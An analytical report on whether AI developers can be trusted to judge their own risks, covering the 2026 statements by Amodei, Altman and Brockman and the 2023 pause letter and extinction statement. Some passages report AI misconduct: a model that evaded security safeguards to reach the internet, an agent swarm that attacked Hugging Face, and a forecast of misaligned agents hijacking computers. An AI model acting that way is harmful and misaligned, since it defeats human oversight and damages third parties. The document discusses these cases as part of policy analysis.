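# Can AI developers be trusted to judge the risks of their own work? Public warnings, incentives and the calls for a pause

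## What does it mean to trust developers' judgment of risk?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Leaders and employees of these companies have warned for years that such models could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, while continuing to build them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the US government should have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Neither company proposed to stop building advanced AI. Altman and Brockman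 wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

A person can, without contradiction, think a technology is dangerous and also think it is less dangerous if careful people help build it. That is roughly Amodei's position. He holds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, and that a responsible company near the front can push its competitors towards better practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Even so, outsiders are in an awkward position, because the same few people give both the warning and the reassurance, and their companies hold much of the evidence for both.

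### Where a developer has to judge

Work on a model begins with pretraining, a long and expensive computation in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Further training shapes how it behaves. Staff then use the model in their own work, including research on its successor, sometimes well before the company sells access to customers. Someone has to judge the risk at several points in this process, usually an employee of the developer.

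Before training a model, a company has to forecast from earlier models whether it could secure and control the new one. Anthropic faced this judgment in November, when it moved pretraining of its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the move.

The next decision is whether a model is ready for internal use. A model can do damage from inside the company that made it, and it can speed up the development of a more capable successor. Anthropic has introduced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The gap between the two figures suggests that this kind of judgment is still unsettled.

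The most familiar kind of risk judgment happens before release, when the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and reports the tests in a system card. Amodei now thinks that assessing risk only at this stage is too late. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposal that companies also assess risk each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally.

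After an incident, the developer has to work out what happened, how serious it was and when to resume work. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Altman and Brockman say the pause had "a real competitive cost", and they complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards.

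### Four questions inside one

Asking whether AI developers can be trusted to judge risk raises at least four questions: whether they mean what they say (sincerity), whether they are in a position to know it (knowledge), whether they tell all they know (candour), and whether the decision should be theirs at all (authority).

A surgeon's advice shows how the answers to these questions can differ. A man with a painful knee asks whether he needs an operation. The surgeon sincerely says yes, and would have the same operation herself. She knows a lot about how the operation goes but less about how patients do with physiotherapy, because those who recover that way never come back to her. She mentions the risk of infection but not that her own complication rate is above the hospital's average. However good her advice, it is for him to decide whether less pain next year is worth two months off work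 now. Knowing that she is sincere therefore gives him little help in deciding what to do, since she is only partly informed, less than candid, and has no authority over the final choice.

Critics of the AI companies often start by questioning their sincerity. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* records the suspicion that talk of catastrophe is a marketing ploy, since a product able to destroy the world must be powerful. But a sincere chief executive could still be wrong, so developers' knowledge matters too. Amodei himself acknowledged in September that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported.

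Even a sincere and well-informed speaker can leave things out, so candour needs to be considered separately. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their conclusions without its editorial control. It may remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The promise is useful because a company's own account of itself may be selective. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that written risk reports can solve the problem, since a developer could game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with a Californian law, SB 53, alongside its existing safety policy, and reads this as one submission for the law and another "for real".

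The executives concede the most on authority, at least in words. Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever had earlier called for the public to set the limits on such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

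In practice, it is harder to leave the judgment of risk to developers. Altman and Brockman propose to base the first thresholds largely on perplexity, a technical measure of how well a model predicts text, and choosing the measure is already part of the decision. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their essay, Downes (2026) calls the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems hasty, since Altman and Brockman do ask developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. But they don't give a figure for any threshold or name a body to enforce one.

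### Four kinds of statement

The kind of claim a developer makes matters as much as who makes it, because developers' public statements mix claims that rest on very different evidence.

Some judgments of risk are claims that a model can do something. Anthropic said in October that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits across eight computational tasks. A developer's expertise is most useful for claims like this, because it has the model first and can run the test again. Once it publishes the circuits, other people can check them. One success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools.

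Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are different, because there are no past extinctions to count. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. To reach that figure, he has to judge how fast models will improve, how well training will control them, and what rival companies, governments and criminals will do. His daily work with models informs only the first two judgments. If, as Amodei argues, the risk depends on the builders' choices, then a builder's estimate of the risk is partly a prediction of its own good behaviour. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Thezvi reasonably objects that Amodei does not explain why the company would find this out in time.

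To claim that a safeguard is adequate, a developer needs to know what the model can do and what an attacker, or the model itself, will try against the safeguard. If testers fail to break it, the developer learns that those testers couldn't do so in the time they had, but others might still succeed. Altman and Brockman say that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which would make this judgment more difficult as more comes to depend on it. Calling a safeguard adequate also means deciding how much remaining risk is tolerable. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments to make sure that it has "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems before going further. Engineers can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but everyone whom a failure would hurt should have a say in what failure rate is acceptable.

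Finally, a speaker may recommend a policy. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the last is mainly about machine learning. The first depends on chip supplies and the intentions of foreign governments, and thezvi, who does not run an AI lab, disputes it by arguing that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. The second requires weighing cures and growth against danger, and a model builder's judgment on that counts no more than anyone else's. Amodei also makes a legal claim, that rival companies need a waiver from competition law before they can agree to slow down together.

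Trusting developers' judgment of risk can mean accepting their account of what happened, their forecasts or their policy advice. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei estimated in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with human intentions, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He then used the episode to argue for slowing down. Investigators can examine the record of what the agents did in July, but the next swarm's capability is a forecast. His estimate also assumes that training will not have improved the agents' aims and that no safeguard will hold. A reader can accept the account of the attack and still want separate reasons for the forecast, the assumptions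 and the slowdown. Likewise, a developer with a poor argument about China may still be right about what its model did last week.

### Who is speaking

People who speak publicly in this debate differ in what they can see and what they stand to lose. Executives such as Amodei and Altman can see the whole company, including its finances, and can act on their own warnings, but they also answer to investors. Employees such as Hubinger work close to the models but depend on the company for pay and continued access. Former employees can speak more freely, though their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

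Academics can usually publish without a company's consent, but they seldom see a model before its release, and many also hold posts in industry. Outside critics are the most mixed group, and they are not necessarily disinterested. Downes and thezvi are commentators. Aiden Gomez, who asks why a few dominant firms should set safety standards for the whole world, founded Cohere, a smaller AI developer that competes with the companies he criticises. David Sacks, who says that companies wanting to slow down can simply do so, used to advise the White House on AI.

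Agreement between people with different stakes deserves some weight. Infobae found that Amodei's September essay matched Coxon's diagnosis point by point and differed only on the remedy, because Amodei did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. (By the end of November, the company had unilaterally postponed a training run.) Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. But Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei formed their views in the same small community, and Coxon and Hubinger worked for Amodei, so their agreement is better evidence to an outsider that they are sincere than that they are right.

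### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

Someone who judges a risk has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose from their conclusion. The term refers to the person's position and doesn't imply misconduct. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict of interest even if she rules fairly.

By this definition, every frontier developer has a conflict of interest. Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history two weeks before Amodei's November essay, and its shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day he published it. The essay may not have caused the rise, since the shares had fallen the week before and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was about to make an announcement on encryption. Tangermann's *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization* had made a similar complaint in January about an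 earlier warning from Amodei, which appeared while Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $350 billion. The conflict can also give developers a reason to understate risk. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that finds its next model too dangerous to train has to accept that kind of delay. A conflict of interest cannot show that a claim is false, but it is a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word.

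Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Sacks accuses the leading developers of this, arguing that when they ask for government intervention, they are asking for protection from competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has drawn charges of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

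The best way to test the charge of self-interest is to check who would bear the costs of the proposed rule. Amodei's outline would bind only frontier companies, exempt smaller ones, let individual states pass stricter laws, and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. That would be a poor way to shut out small competitors. Gomez's complaint is about authority, so it would stand even if the rules were good. Even proof of self-interest would not settle whether the public should want the rule, since a regulation can suit a large firm and also protect everyone else.

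### Before 2023

AI developers were signing public statements about the risks of AI well before the present companies led the field. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 early signatories, including all three founders of DeepMind. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also includes Sutskever, then at Google, and Elon Musk. The signatories did not ask for a pause or a limit, or state a probability of disaster, so people who disagreed deeply about the danger could all sign. Two years later the institute brought researchers together at Asilomar in California, which GeekWire noted was the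 site of a famous 1975 meeting on the limits of biotechnology. The researchers' meeting led to the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Supporters of the principles agreed that development teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", that catastrophic risks need planning in proportion to their expected impact, and that AI systems able to improve themselves recursively need strict controls. The principles also gave designers and builders "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape the moral implications of advanced AI, but named nobody to check how they used it. In 2023 signatories went further, calling for a six-month pause in training in one letter and listing extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in another.

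## What did the open letters of 2023 say, and who signed them?

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (an AI model that writes text). Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement, but none had signed the letter.

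### The argument of the March letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is about 600 words long and starts from the premise that AI systems able to compete with people could pose "profound risks to society and humanity". In support, the institute listed books and papers on quite different dangers, including a critique of ever-larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

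The institute noted that the Asilomar principles had called for planning in proportion to the stakes. Its second premise was that this planning was not happening, and that AI labs were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". If that was right, developers did not know enough to judge their own work.

The institute then asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, whether they should automate even the fulfilling jobs, and whether they should develop minds that might replace humanity or risk losing control of civilisation. It wrote that "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". A pause in training would address the last two worries better than the first two, because companies could already produce propaganda and automate work with the models they had, while replacement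 and loss of control depend mainly on stronger models.

The institute said companies should develop powerful AI only when they have good grounds for confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The more a system could change, the stronger those grounds should be. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI had recently conceded something close to it, writing that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced companies to limit how fast they increase their computing power. The institute quoted the passage and added, "That point is now," so their stated positions differed more on timing than on principle.

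### What the institute asked for

The central demand was for all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". Those conditions matter because a company that stops alone falls behind, and one that cannot see whether its rivals have stopped has reason to suspect that they haven't. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

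During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, the institute cited as precedent the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), which require that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". That standard is weaker, since a car with good brakes and airbags meets it even though nobody could show beyond a reasonable doubt that the car will never hurt anyone.

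The institute said that it was not calling for a pause in AI development in general, and wanted researchers to make existing models more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that people could also keep using products already on the market. The institute wanted developers to help policymakers set up new regulators, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and find ways to tell real material from synthetic. It also called for auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

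The institute argued that a pause was possible because societies had already held back human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. In the FAQ, it added the halt in some genetic experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference. Such restraints apply to a type of experiment, so a scientist can usually tell in advance whether a planned experiment is covered. A company in March 2023 would have found it harder to tell whether the proposed pause covered its next model.

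### How would anyone measure "more powerful"?

The letter contains no measure of power. Responding to this objection in its FAQ, the institute said that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy, and that a pause "could, for example" apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. Elsewhere in the FAQ it restated the demand as a pause on "models larger than GPT-4", but size is a different measure, usually the number of adjustable values inside a model.

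Size, computation and ability tend to rise together, but not always. A smaller model can outperform a larger one if its developer trains it for longer or on better data, and improved methods can get more ability out of the same computation. One practical advantage of basing a pause on computation is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training. It can test a model's abilities only after the training that the pause was meant to prevent.

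Even a threshold based on computation would have been hard to apply, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much it had used for GPT-4. Any other company would have had to guess whether its next run exceeded the threshold. The institute knew about the secrecy. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, complained that OpenAI's report departed from normal practice by leaving out details of the model. A government could have avoided the guesswork by choosing a number itself, but the institute did not propose one.

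The letter left other terms open too. It did not say how the pause would be verified or by whom, and it did not name the "key actors", although the institute wrote in the FAQ that only a very small pool of companies could train such models. It also did not say what would end the pause, so people who wanted a short break and people who wanted an open-ended halt could both have signed. "At least" six months allows for a much longer pause, and the institute conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Yet it also reassured readers that six months was too short for foreign competitors to catch up. That reassurance covers a brief pause, but it gets weaker the longer companies wait for the rest of the programme.

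### When it appeared, and how many signed

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but probably became public on the night of 28 to 29 March. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, linked to it in a forum post stamped 04:04 on 29 March. If the stamp is in universal time, it was still the evening of 28 March in California, which would explain why accounts give both days. Jessica Mathews of Fortune, writing on 30 March, also said the letter was published the day before (Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*).

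The letter was still under embargo when someone shared it on social media. Before the Future of Life Institute was ready, people maliciously added names to the list, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to deny that he had signed. The institute said that it then improved its process, and it vouched for the names at the top of the list. On one of its letter pages, it describes its checks as email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of staff. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration.

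The reported totals vary widely. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 signatures on the morning of 29 March, and Mathews counted more than 1,200 a day later. On 31 March the Future of Life Institute claimed over 30,000 in its newsletter. The journalists probably counted the names on display, while the institute counted everyone who had filled in the form. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the total above 50,000 by the end of May, but the institute's own page listed 33,705 signatures in February 2026 and 31,810 by August. The 50,000 figure may include submissions that later failed the checks. "More than 30,000" is the safest total, though it also depends on the institute's vetting.

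### Who was behind it

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014, and its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is a charity under American tax law, so its donors get tax relief, and it appears in the European Union's register of organisations that try to influence policy there. Neither the letter nor the FAQ names the institute's donors, although readers checking for conflicts of interest would want to know who they are.

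The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused non-profits and several experts, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from the Quebec research centre that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March. The other signatories first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. They included Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and been its largest early donor, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

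By the end of March, over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed the letter, according to the institute. One of the executives, Emad Mostaque, ran an AI developer, Stability AI. But few companies were able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so hardly any of the 1,800 can have run such a company, and nearly everyone who signed was asking other people to stop.

### What early signatories thought they were signing

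Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked some of the first signatories why they had signed. They wrote their paper, *Why They're Worried*, for a spring 2023 course, and it was not peer reviewed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Thirty-seven people, about a quarter, contributed. Of these, 21 spoke with the students, and others filled in one of two online forms. The contributors came from five continents and included computer scientists, law professors and company heads. They approved what the students wrote about them.

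Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had really expected one. Some did want one. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back and let everyone breathe. Others objected to the letter they had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

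They signed anyway, hoping to reach developers, regulators or the public. Reiner said a public call for restraint "gives some cover to companies for being cautious" when they fear falling behind. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, thought the signatures would make no difference by themselves, but that regulators would. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks even though the moratorium failed.

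A large majority of them also did not foresee the extreme outcomes described in the letter. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Most expected more immediate harms, including convincing falsehoods, political manipulation, better phishing, and scams using cloned voices. Several worried about people growing attached to chatbots, and most worried about lost jobs. Some were angry about the pay and treatment of the workers who label training data, or about the concentration of power in a few companies.

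Despite their separate worries, participants shared the complaint that companies were releasing AI models even though nobody could explain why the models gave the answers they did. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), pointed out that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not simply build one and let the public try it. Everyone who took part thought development was going too fast, and no signatory thought AI could be left entirely to the free market. They disagreed on how much regulation to have. Vardi and the MIT researcher Phillip Isola raised the idea of treating advanced AI like nuclear and biological weapons, while Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

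This is a small and lopsided sample. Three-quarters of the people approached did not contribute, MIT is over-represented, and the first signatories were mostly experts whom the institute had invited, so they may differ from the thousands who signed later. Most of the conversations took place in April and May, after weeks of public argument about the letter, and some signatories may have remembered their reasons as milder than they were. We can't infer from the study what share of the full list feared extinction. But a few honest respondents are enough to establish that some people signed without believing the premises or wanting the remedy. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that one weighs up such a document, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

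### One sentence in May

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence in place of a long letter so that more people could agree on it. The resulting 22-word statement appeared on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like other dangers to whole societies, including pandemics and nuclear war.

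The Center for AI Safety explained in a preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously, meaning that each of these experts would also know that the others did. A researcher who fears looking like a crank may keep quiet until they know that others share their concern. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

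Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at the statement's release, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had just left Google. Amodei and Bengio also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but none from Meta, according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*. The organisers seem to have checked signatures more carefully than the Future of Life Institute had at first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes confirming each signatory by email or personal contact.

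People who agreed on little else signed the May statement. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had complained that the March letter did not go far enough. He told Fast Company, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, that the statement sounds true whether one thinks the problem is more or less under control or expects AI to kill everyone by default. A May signature is therefore clearer evidence than a March one that the signatory takes extinction seriously, but it reveals almost nothing about how likely they think extinction is or what they would give up to prevent it.

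| | March letter | May statement |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if companies fail to agree | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority; no named actor, measure or deadline |
| Cost to the signer | Little for most people; for the head of a frontier developer, a public call to halt the company's own next model | No change in conduct; some exposure from linking one's own product with extinction |
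| Signatories | More than 30,000, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak | More than 350 at release, including Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio |

Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that many leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed the second. The most obvious explanation is that the second letter, a single sentence released in May, committed its signatories to less. It left Altman free to run OpenAI as before. Had he signed the first letter in March, he would have been calling on OpenAI to hold off on any successor to GPT-4, and anyone could have cited his signature against him if the company had gone ahead. He would also have been endorsing the claims that the race was out of control and that people in his position should not be making the decisions.

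Competition only partly explains why the heads of leading AI companies did not sign. In its FAQ, the institute guessed that the leading developers would themselves like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and argued that a joint commitment would relieve that pressure. That pressure is a good reason for a company not to stop alone, but a weaker reason for refusing to sign a call for everyone to stop together, unless the executive expects others to cheat. The pause would also have affected companies unevenly. It would have stopped OpenAI at the level it had already reached, while a competitor still behind GPT-4 could have spent the six months catching up. Hassabis and Amodei did not sign either, so immediate harm to their companies can hardly be the only reason.

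They may simply have thought the pause was a bad idea. Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, which was a fair complaint because the letter gave no way to measure how powerful a system was. Anyone who already believed, as Amodei does now, that it is better to have careful companies at the front could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and still reject a pause.

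## How were the 2023 letters received, and what did they change?

By 31 March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter became public, four researchers whose work it cited had objected to it. Other critics said that nobody could enforce a pause, that it would help OpenAI's rivals, or that it was far too short. The May statement asked for nothing that would need enforcing, but it revived the complaint that talk of extinction takes attention away from the damage AI is already doing.

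### Hype and present harms

Three of the four objectors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had written the critique of large language models known as "Stochastic Parrots" with Angelina McMillan-Major. The four co-authors replied to the letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They were partly concerned that people who read of "powerful digital minds" might imagine a sentient being behind a chatbot's text, trust the text too readily, and blame the software for what its makers did.

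They also said that the institute had addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as exploited workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was too sweeping, since the institute had warned about machine-made propaganda and asked for watermarks, which they supported. But it had not mentioned the workers or the data. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them accountable for what their products produce. They agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide the future of AI, but they didn't want academics to decide it either, because most depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted the people most affected, including gig workers and artists, to have a say.

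The fourth objector was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had argued that present-day AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He also said that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter.

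That rule is reasonable, but the letter breaks it. The Future of Life Institute cited extensive research as showing that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks". Bender and her co-authors deny that the systems have such intelligence, and Dori-Hacohen argued that the risks don't depend on it. They had all found serious risks, but not risks from human-competitive intelligence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the institute had also cited, stood by the letter.

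Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a well-known sceptic about language models, agreed with the criticism about hype but signed anyway. On the day he signed, he asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. He did not think the models were close to human-level general intelligence, but he wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that they could still "rip apart our social fabric" because they were unreliable and companies were releasing them everywhere at once. His main worry was "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals or terrorists, according to NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). A person can therefore think the institute overrated the technology and still want companies to slow down. But a pause in training stronger models would have left the mediocre ones in use, so Marcus's reasons fit the letter's demands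 for regulation and liability better than its call for a pause.

### Enforcement and China

Bill Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called a pause impractical and nearly impossible to enforce without government involvement, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). The institute's fallback, a government moratorium, raises the problem of getting countries to cooperate. The business writer Josh Bernoff guessed that an international agreement would take a decade, and asked whether anyone would trust China, Russia and Saudi Arabia to restrain AI development (*Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic*).

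Tegmark thought lobbyists were exaggerating the problem of China to derail regulation. He told Semafor that China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had, because the Communist Party was terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He added that the computing centres needed for the largest models are big enough to detect from space. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that a government can slow down AI if it wants to (Axios, 2023, *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*).

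These replies show that Beijing can restrain Chinese companies, but not that it would stop training powerful models itself. A government can keep chatbots off the market for political reasons while paying for the research behind them. Satellites might reveal a data centre, but an inspector would need to know what its owner is running there.

### Who stood to gain

In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis wrote that the call "smacks of hypocrisy" because it would give OpenAI's rivals, many of which employed signatories, time to catch up. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, made the same charge against Elon Musk. Tegmark found the idea "quite hilarious". He told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that it was not about one company. Reuters also reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the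 institute, correcting an earlier version of the story that had called it the primary donor.

Musk's conduct gave the suspicion some support. He registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, almost three weeks before the letter came out (Fox Business, *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*). By mid-April, Business Insider had reported that he bought thousands of the processors on which developers train AI models. In July he announced that he was entering the AI race with xAI, whose stated purpose was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). None of this broke the terms of the pause, because a new company starts well below the level of GPT-4.

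So Musk was preparing to compete with OpenAI when he signed a call that would have held OpenAI back. This is a good reason to discount his signature, though he had also signed the institute's letter on AI safety in 2015, long before he had this motive. We can infer little from his case about the motives of Yoshua Bengio or Marcus. Hoffman had an interest too, since he co-founded the AI company Inflection. Spinellis's point about the effect of the pause would hold even if every signatory had good motives.

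### The case that six months was too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the institute was understating the danger. In TIME, he argued that the critical point comes when AI becomes smarter than people, and that a company might pass it without noticing because nobody can calculate where it lies. He said researchers don't know how to make such a system care about human beings, and couldn't learn from their failures as engineers in other fields do, because the first serious one would kill everyone. He thought a solution could take 30 years or more.

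He therefore wanted a worldwide moratorium with no end date and no exception for armed forces. States would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every specialised processor sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing centre, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

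Many readers took this as a call for violence, or even for nuclear first strikes. Yudkowsky answered that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force differs from violence. He meant the risk of nuclear retaliation by the country whose data centre was hit. He conceded that treaties normally bind only those who sign them, and that striking an outsider would be extraordinary, though Israel had bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981.

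Yudkowsky addressed enforcement more directly than the institute did, saying what states should limit and what they should do to a country that refused. But his argument depends almost entirely on the premise that everyone will die if anyone builds such a system under present conditions. In the TIME essay he mostly asserts this, with comparisons such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a strong computer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent would have to weigh it against the risk that an airstrike on a nuclear power starts a war, and could easily decide against the strike.

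### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI's leaders said little about the letter in public. Sam Altman gave his main response at an event at MIT on 13 April. He complained that the letter lacked technical nuance but agreed with "parts of the thrust", and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it. This was at best a partial answer, because the institute wanted developers to show that a system would be safe before they trained it, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 after training it.

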